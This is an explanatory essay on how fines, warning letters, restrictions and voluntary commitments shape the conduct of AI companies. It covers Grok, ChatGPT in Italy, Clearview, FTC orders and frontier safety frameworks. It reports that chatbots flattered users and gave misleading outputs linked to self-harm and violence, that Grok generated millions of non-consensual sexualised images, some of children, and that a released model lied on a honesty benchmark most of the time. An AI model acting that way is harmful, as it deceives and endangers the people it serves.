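Differences between the letters probably explain much of the large contrast with the FTC's 30 out of 30. An FTC letter identifies a particular claim by a particular company, while a tax letter may only mention that audits happen. Paying a tax bill also costs more than deleting a claim. In an earlier version of their analysis, Antinyan and Asatryan found that letters worked better on people who were late with a payment, whom the authority presumably already knew to owe money. They also found that effects were weaker in the long run and that selective reporting of successful trials had somewhat inflated the estimates.

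All these figures describe people who received letters, so they do not show that a letter to one taxpayer makes a neighbour pay. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) conclude in a summary for policymakers that letters complement ordinary enforcement and cannot replace it. This fits the evidence from American paper mills, where formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect on the recipients or anyone else.

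A warning letter would probably be less useful as a reminder to an AI company than to a taxpayer. The company's lawyers already know which laws apply to it, so the letter has to work mainly as a threat.

### The attorneys general and the chatbots

State attorneys general wrote jointly to AI companies about child safety in August 2025. They were evidently not satisfied with the response, because they wrote again in December and still saw a need for "much stronger child-safety and operational safeguards", according to Inside Investigator.

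The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced the December letter, which 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists Microsoft, Apple and the companion chatbot Replika among the recipients. The attorneys general objected mainly to "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily, for example by encouraging an angry person to act on impulse. Delusional outputs are false or likely to mislead. The attorneys general cited chatbot conversations that had led to mental health crises, self-harm and violence.

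They asked the companies to adopt policies on such outputs, notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones, and keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these measures, so the product changes themselves could come later. The FTC can check a web page to confirm that a false claim has been removed. But to learn whether a chatbot has become less sycophantic, an attorney general would have to test it on many conversations before and after the change, and no law sets a limit on sycophancy.

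The legal threat rested on general laws. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general argued that sycophantic and delusional outputs were "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users), and that state law already required companies to warn users of risks and avoid marketing defective products. Courts had rarely applied such laws to chatbot conversations. The states' power to regulate AI was also in dispute. Two weeks before the December letter, 36 attorneys general had urged Congress not to ban state AI laws, California Insider reports.

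Any sender of a joint letter can sue, which still gives it an advantage over a letter from a single agency. If each of 42 attorneys general had only a 2% chance of suing a company that did nothing, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one lawsuit would be 57%. They consult one another, though, so the actual figure could be well above or below this.

Companies could send their commitments privately, so a company that did not reply publicly did not necessarily refuse. Later product changes would also be hard to attribute to the letter, because companies were already under pressure from private lawsuits to make them. On 7 January, nine days before the deadline, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle cases brought by families who said the chatbots had harmed their children. A company that added protections for teenagers that month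 could have been responding to the letter, the settlement, or the prospect of more lawsuits.

### Grok's images of real people

A scandal in January 2026 gives a closer look at what makes an AI company change a product, because journalists and regulators recorded it almost day by day. It involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok through its own app and website, or on Musk's social network X, where it has a public account. In late December users began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

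*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. It estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

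Few harms from AI are this easy to detect. The images were on a public account, so outsiders without access to the company's records could count them within days, much as a water regulator can read a paper mill's monthly reports.

The companies made several changes during the year, each of which left something out.

| Change in 2026 | What came shortly before it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
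| 8 January: X limits Grok's image tool to paying users | Press coverage, a request from the British regulator Ofcom, investigations in several countries | Paying users; the app and website |
| 14 January: X says Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; an Ofcom investigation; a California investigation the same day | The app and website |
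| 21 January: the Philippines restores access after xAI promises to remove certain tools | A Philippine block on 16 January | Other countries, if the promise covered only the Philippines |
| By 19 March: xAI limits image-making on the app and website to subscribers | Ofcom's tests of Grok on X; a lawsuit by three teenagers on 16 March | Subscribers |
| By October: X closes a gap in its age checks for pornography | Ofcom tells X about the gap | Grok, which was not involved |

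A letter could have prompted the first change. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews, and X introduced the paywall a day before the deadline. But the press coverage and the other governments' investigations were just as recent. National blocks are a less likely cause, because Indonesia announced the first one two days after the paywall. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) nevertheless presents the paywall as a response to bans in Malaysia and Indonesia as well as to investigations.

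The company also had a commercial reason to do as little as possible. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement on the site had just reached a record high. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but it gave anyone who still wanted to make them a reason to subscribe. Virginia's attorney general later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable".

X announced the second and more substantial change after five days of much heavier pressure. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The next day Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block a site in Britain. The prime minister had already said he wanted all options to be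 available. These events came too close together for the dates to show which mattered most.

Grok's account on X began to ignore most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Ofcom could regulate what appeared on X, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because British law did not cover this. X may therefore have changed only what a regulator could punish, but it is equally plausible that it changed only what the public could see.

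The Philippine block offers the best evidence that a sanction worked. The government blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI promised to remove tools that endangered children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, citing X's new safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February. A block gives a company a reason to hurry, which a fine usually does not. If a block costs $500,000 a day, fixing the product a week earlier saves $3.5 million. A fine that arrives in two years may be the same whether the company fixes the product this week or next. But the pressure ends when a government restores access, and all three did so within about three weeks, before they could know whether the safeguards would last.

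Private lawsuits came too late to explain the January changes, unless the company acted because it expected them. On 15 January, the day after X announced its second change, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images of her. The same day, campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. The three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, three days before the new limits on the app and website. Their case could have prompted those limits, but a company would normally need longer to plan such a change, and Ofcom had been testing Grok on X since February.

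The press contributed to every step. Reporters found the images, counted them and showed what each restriction had missed. Without them, Ofcom would have had less to ask about on 5 January. Publicity and regulation are therefore complementary explanations here, since reporters detected the problems and governments threatened action.

### After the January promises

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

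Official decisions came slowly. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. Ofcom had reached no finding by mid-October, nine months after it opened its case. It had tested X and Grok from its own accounts and gathered evidence with legally binding information requests. The EU's AI Office can also send such requests to developers of general-purpose models.

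Ofcom found that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it. Of all the changes, this is the easiest to attribute to a regulator's warning, because Ofcom had found the fault itself and the fault had little to do with the public scandal. X also knew that Ofcom was already investigating it and could impose a very large fine. Ofcom then dropped that part of the investigation without deciding whether X had broken the law. This saved the agency time, but another platform with the same gap could conclude that it is safe to wait until Ofcom notices.

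A fine on X over other matters also led to corrections, though more slowly. The EU fined the company €120 million at the end of 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies the following July (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The EU's separate investigation of Grok on X was still undecided in early December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services. One of X's three annual reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". None of them mentioned Grok, a warning sign the EU could have followed up.

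On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the former xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Virginia asked for $2,500 per wilful violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million. The company told Rankin that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

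Virginia also alleges that X's January announcements were false or misleading, because users could still make the images on the app and website. If the court agrees, companies will have to consider that a false promise made in response to a warning can bring a penalty. This would make warning letters more useful, since an agency could sue over a false reply even when it would struggle to prove the original violation.

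The case provides little evidence about general deterrence. Virginia argued that most major AI developers had already designed their products to prevent such images, so they had little to change. Regulators reached the remaining companies mainly through new rules. In September, Ofcom (2026) told all platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best remedy when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones against X.

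## Early orders and fines against AI companies

Regulators had been publicly punishing AI companies for several years before the Grok scandal. They used consumer-protection and privacy laws, most of them older than ChatGPT, so the cases are about photographs, advertising and personal data more than safety testing. These cases are still the closest thing to a test of exemplary enforcement in this industry.

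### Orders to delete a model

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app. It also used its customers' photographs to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses under a different name, according to JOLT Digest. All Global News reports that NBC News exposed the practice in 2019. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photographs of users who closed their accounts, despite having promised to delete them. Under the settlement the FTC proposed in January 2021, the company had to delete those photographs, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures.

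The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. Without the deletion order, Everalbum would have kept the technology it developed through deception and paid nothing. According to the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and that the FTC had let earlier violators keep such technology.

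Deletion has an advantage over a capped fine because the penalty grows with the model's value, but that value may not last long. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month and its developer replaces it after a year. A deletion order three months after release costs the developer nine months of earnings, or $90 million. An order after 20 months costs the developer nothing, unless it also covers newer models trained on the same data.

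Everalbum's settlement came roughly 20 months after the NBC report. The company had already closed the app, and it said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The order may therefore have placed very little burden on the company.

Well before the FTC acted, Everalbum was leaving face recognition off by default in the European Union and the states of Illinois, Texas and Washington, all of which had specific rules on biometric data. The company apparently adjusted its product wherever a clear rule required consent and accepted the legal risk elsewhere.

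In March 2022, the FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Kurbo, the company's weight-loss app for children, had collected their data without proper parental consent, and WW had to destroy any algorithms built with it. WW's own records contained evidence of the violation, since hundreds of users had registered as 13 or older, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their accounts. Because Congress had authorised fines for violating children's privacy, WW also paid $1.5 million, only a little over 0.1% of its annual revenue.

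The pharmacy chain Rite Aid received a deletion order in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020 it had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid abandoned the system in 2020, when Reuters reported on it. The order came more than three years later and banned the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years, but carried no fine. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the order.

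Journalists exposed the practices at Everalbum and Rite Aid, and both companies had ended them before the orders arrived, so the orders added little specific deterrence. Other companies did learn that a regulator could take away a model as well as money, but nobody seems to have measured whether they became more careful about their training data.

### The order that lasted a year

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases at once as Operation AI Comply. Three involved deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The fifth was against Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature helped users publish false reviews, and Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering any such feature.

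All five companies had advertised their services openly, so the FTC could find the evidence without an inspection. None was a frontier developer, and a frontier developer's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that the operation was about honest advertising and had no bearing on how their company tested its models.

FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but Rytr's lasted about one. The agency set it aside on 22 December 2025, finding that the facts it had alleged did not break the law and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. According to Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which it had to review all its final orders. Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). One of the two,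 chair Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, when the commission approved it 3–2.

A reversal like this makes future orders less threatening, because companies expect them to end sooner. An order that costs $1 million a year for 20 years would amount to about $6.3 million today for a company that discounts future costs at 15% a year. If the company expects the next administration to cancel the order after one year, that figure falls to about $900,000. The company also has a new reason to prolong negotiations until after an election. Any competitor that had removed a similar feature because of the Rytr case gave up sales unnecessarily.

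How far the damage spreads depends on why companies think the FTC changed its mind. If they think it corrected a legal mistake, its threats against plain deception remain credible. The agency made its order against DoNotPay final in February 2025, when Ferguson was already chair. But if they think the reason was political, every order against an AI company looks temporary. The FTC gave both reasons, so companies can believe either. An agency that can bring only one exemplary case would do well to choose one that officials of both parties would have brought, because competitors can also see how much support a case has.

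The FTC's legal reason for setting aside the Rytr order may matter more for AI safety. The agency objected to condemning a product "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes that the agency will require evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair. Under that standard, a developer that skipped a safety test would face little risk of an unfairness charge if its model had not yet hurt anyone, although the FTC could still pursue the developer if it falsely claimed to have run the test.

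### Fines that nobody collected

The American company Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The New York Times brought it to public attention in 2020, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Campaign groups complained to regulators in five European countries in May 2021. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and Britain fined it as well. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in September 2024, 18 months after opening an investigation, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The fines came to roughly €100 million in total.

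*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of its European fines by April 2025. The company appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty allows European regulators to collect such fines in the United States. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it.

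The company also kept collecting photographs. It claimed to hold more than 3 billion images when the campaigners filed their complaints, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The figure was more than 60 billion by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Clearview maintains that European privacy law does not apply to it.

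Greek officials told Solomon that they had never expected Clearview to pay. They had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine as a "name and shame" strategy. OSHA could shame employers that depended on local workers, but Clearview sells mainly to American police forces, which have little reason to care what a Greek regulator thinks.

Clearview's €100 million in unpaid fines may still help keep it out of Europe. The company says it has no customers in the EU, and opening an office or signing a contract there would give regulators something to seize. The Dutch authority has also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview could bring heavy penalties, and it is investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable.

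Clearview's case has not obviously deterred similar companies. Solomon and IrpiMedia found several face-search services still operating, some anonymously and from offshore jurisdictions. PimEyes, the best known, is thought to be registered in Belize and denies that it processes biometric data. Companies like these could learn from Clearview's case to keep their assets out of Europe.

Most frontier developers could not ignore European fines as Clearview has without giving up a large market. They sell subscriptions in Europe and have offices there, so regulators have assets to seize. A developer that publishes a model for free download and earns nothing in the country that fines it is closer to Clearview's position.

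### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met them, and Fortune (2023) reported the same day that ChatGPT was available again in Italy.

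OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data and linked to it where people would see it before signing up. It had added a form that let people object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion, and another that let users keep their conversations out of training. New users had to give a date of birth, and the system rejected anyone who said they were under 13. OpenAI offered the objection form across Europe, so the Italian regulator's order also affected users in other European countries.

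Some of these changes were paperwork, including a new legal justification for OpenAI's use of the data. The opt-out changed OpenAI's practice because it affected what went into later models. The age check relied on children telling the truth. None of the changes altered the model OpenAI had already trained. On correcting false statements about people, OpenAI said only that it was continuing its research.

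OpenAI met the two remaining conditions less fully. Both fell due after ChatGPT had returned, when the pressure on the company had eased, as it also did once Grok was back after the blocks of 2026. OpenAI had to give the authority a plan for real age verification by the end of May, but it sent a list of possible methods. In late September it said it had chosen an outside company to do the checks. It was also supposed to agree on a national information campaign with the authority. Instead, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and notices in two newspapers without consulting the authority, which objected strongly.

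The risk that other countries would copy Italy explains OpenAI's haste in April much better than lost Italian sales do. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and adding a few forms was an easy way to protect the whole European market. Italy alone brought in little revenue. OpenAI later said that its eventual fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000.

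### The fine and its fate in court

The Italian authority finished its investigation on 2 November 2024, more than 19 months after the fault, and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI the following month. It found, among other things, that the company had not reported the data breach to it, had trained its models without establishing a legal basis, and had failed to run the information campaign. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

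OpenAI appealed and never paid. A court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The court ruled that the authority had lost the power to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It created an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach. The Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian authority had opened formal proceedings. The court held that the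 Italian authority should then have sent the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can take over the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects it to do so. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that Ireland may have no authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, in which case nobody can punish that conduct. If so, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could end all their cases by opening a European subsidiary before they decide. A single judge issued the ruling, and in June 2026 the Italian authority could still appeal to the country's supreme court, according to PPC Land (2026).

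If the ruling stands, delay reduces the present value of a fine and also gives a developer time to choose its regulator. The ruling does less to weaken emergency restrictions like the one of March 2023. ADVANT Nctm notes that a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures when another country's authority leads the case. The GDPR limits these measures to three months, about three times as long as OpenAI needed to get ChatGPT back online.

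### Why the restriction achieved more than the fine

The restriction led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the fine came 19 months after the fault and produced no known change before the court annulled it. But the two differed in more than speed. OpenAI could end the restriction by making a list of required changes, most of them inexpensive. The fine punished past conduct, some of which OpenAI had already corrected. An order with the same list and a large daily penalty might have worked as well as shutting OpenAI out of the market.

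Two Irish cases also suggest that interrupting a company's plans is effective. In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts after discussions with the Irish regulator. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical filters, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports. In August 2024, the regulator asked a court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently. Neither company had paid a fine, but each had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to use the data soon and a long dispute would have delayed that.

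DeepSeek is a counterexample. Italy banned it for failing to engage with European privacy law, and the ban was still in force in 2026. The company apparently did not value the Italian market enough to negotiate. Such a ban may protect users, but it does not make the developer change the product it sells elsewhere.

Restrictions also carry a risk that fines do not, because the regulator imposes them before it has proved a violation. If the regulator is wrong, the company cannot recover the lost weeks, and users lose a service they may depend on. Restrictions are therefore easier to justify when they are short and the company can fix the suspected fault quickly.

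### Fines and the companies that escaped them

GDPR fines are a useful test of general deterrence because regulators have announced some very large ones but rarely impose any. Only 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land (2026). Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totalling €47,000.

Collection is slow too. Ireland has fined large technology companies more than €4 billion since 2018 but received only about €20 million, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*. Much of the rest is under appeal, so companies may still have to pay. But courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that European regulators have announced since 2018. A Luxembourg court struck down one of these, Amazon's €746 million fine, in March 2026. The court largely agreed that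 Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly considered whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

Even so, the law changed many firms' behavior. Lukic, Skiera and Miller's *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared websites subject to the GDPR with others that were not. Trackers, the small programs that follow people from site to site, became more common in both groups, but the GDPR websites had about four fewer than they would otherwise have had. The figure was about three in a stricter comparison that used only American visitors to non-European websites as the control group. A summary from Goethe University Frankfurt adds that fines "might have played a role", but the comparison measures the effect of the whole law and cannot isolate the fines.

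Firms' beliefs about regulators seem to matter. The economist Garrett Johnson (2024) reviewed research on the GDPR and reported that the law's effects varied between countries according to how strict firms thought the national regulator was. Foreign firms with European customers sometimes complied better than European ones. He suggests that they feared fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. These firms did the opposite of Clearview, probably because they had European sales to lose. A large potential fine can therefore influence firms that have never been fined, although the studies do not show how much one more actual fine would add.

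Changes in cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, are another sign of compliance. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) tracked banners in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024 and found a general improvement in privacy. Website owners initiated most of the improvements. The specialist suppliers that provide many sites' banners had limited influence, so pressure on a few suppliers does not explain most of the change. Anyone can check a banner by visiting the site, so the finding is weak evidence of how companies perform duties that outsiders cannot see.

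Some firms want to comply but misunderstand what the law requires, and fining another company is unlikely to help them. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study of 15 British technology start-ups whose efforts to comply were often misdirected. They needed guidance from the regulator more than they needed to see another violator punished.

There is little evidence that Italy's action against OpenAI deterred other AI companies. In July 2026 the Italian authority fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. The authority found gaps in the information given to users and weak age checks, two of the faults for which it had restricted ChatGPT more than three years earlier. Character.AI is one company, and others may have paid more attention, but its chatbot is popular with teenagers, so it had good reason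 to follow the OpenAI case.

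## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

Fines and orders deter AI companies only if the companies behave better than they would with no penalty. Voluntary commitments come closest to showing how companies behave in that case. Since 2023, leading developers have publicly promised to test their models, protect them from theft and hold back any they cannot make safe, with no fine for breaking these promises. The comparison is imperfect because the same companies also faced lawsuits, privacy regulators and the prospect of new laws.

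### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. The AGORA archive reproduces the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

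The White House did not say how much testing was enough, and nobody was responsible for checking. Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

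### What the companies could document

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well all 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

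Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Scores varied even more between commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, or eight of 48 possible points, and 11 companies scored zero. That average counts Palantir as zero, but a table in the full paper credits it with all three points, which would raise the average to 23%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points by default.

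Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. These comparisons largely overlap, because six of the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is typical of the later group. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already suited the commitments.

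A score based on disclosure can be too low or too high. A developer that guards its model weights closely but tells nobody how would score zero, while one that publishes an impressive security policy and ignores it would earn full marks. The first developer may have good reasons for its silence, because describing defences can help thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

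The scores also cannot show what the promises changed, because the study had no comparison group of companies that had not signed and no scores from before July 2023. A company that had always tested its models received the same point as one that began testing because of its promise to the White House.

How much companies disclose may depend on who asks. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of them gave some information about their progress to Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Only 12 of the 27 answered a later request from the Brennan Center, a non-profit policy institute. Neither Warner nor the Brennan Center could fine the companies, but Warner could help write a law. The Brennan Center could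 not verify what the companies reported, and it proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, much like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors.

### Late frameworks and awkward thresholds

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is a better test, because anyone can see whether a company kept it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies had joined the original 16 and that twelve companies had published frameworks. At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI.

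Almost a third of the signatories missed the deadline, even though missing it was certain to attract notice. Meeting it would have taken little work, since a few employees might write a framework in several months. Embarrassment alone was therefore too weak a penalty to make some companies produce even a written framework.

The frameworks that did appear were often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. More seriously, they found that the wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

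Even a precise threshold did not always stop a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Grok's developer, xAI, published a draft safety framework made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months late. The new framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but a single score just below the limit is no evidence that xAI manipulated the test.

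In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think system, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a Google spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a similar dispute over wording, which critics later tried to turn into a legal case.

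The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, and no company earned higher than a C+.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes (as Google) | Yes |
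| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes (as Zhipu) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

xAI and Mistral signed in Seoul but received failing grades, so signing is weak evidence of how a company will later behave. But the grades partly reflect the reviewers' outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The reviewers also relied mainly on public documents and had to assume that companies' reports were truthful, so the index shares the main weakness of Wang and colleagues' scores.

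### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set conditional rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains the commitment to pause.

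Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not reliably show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

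Competition was the reason for all this. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Anthropic's view, a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead and would lose its ability to do safety research.

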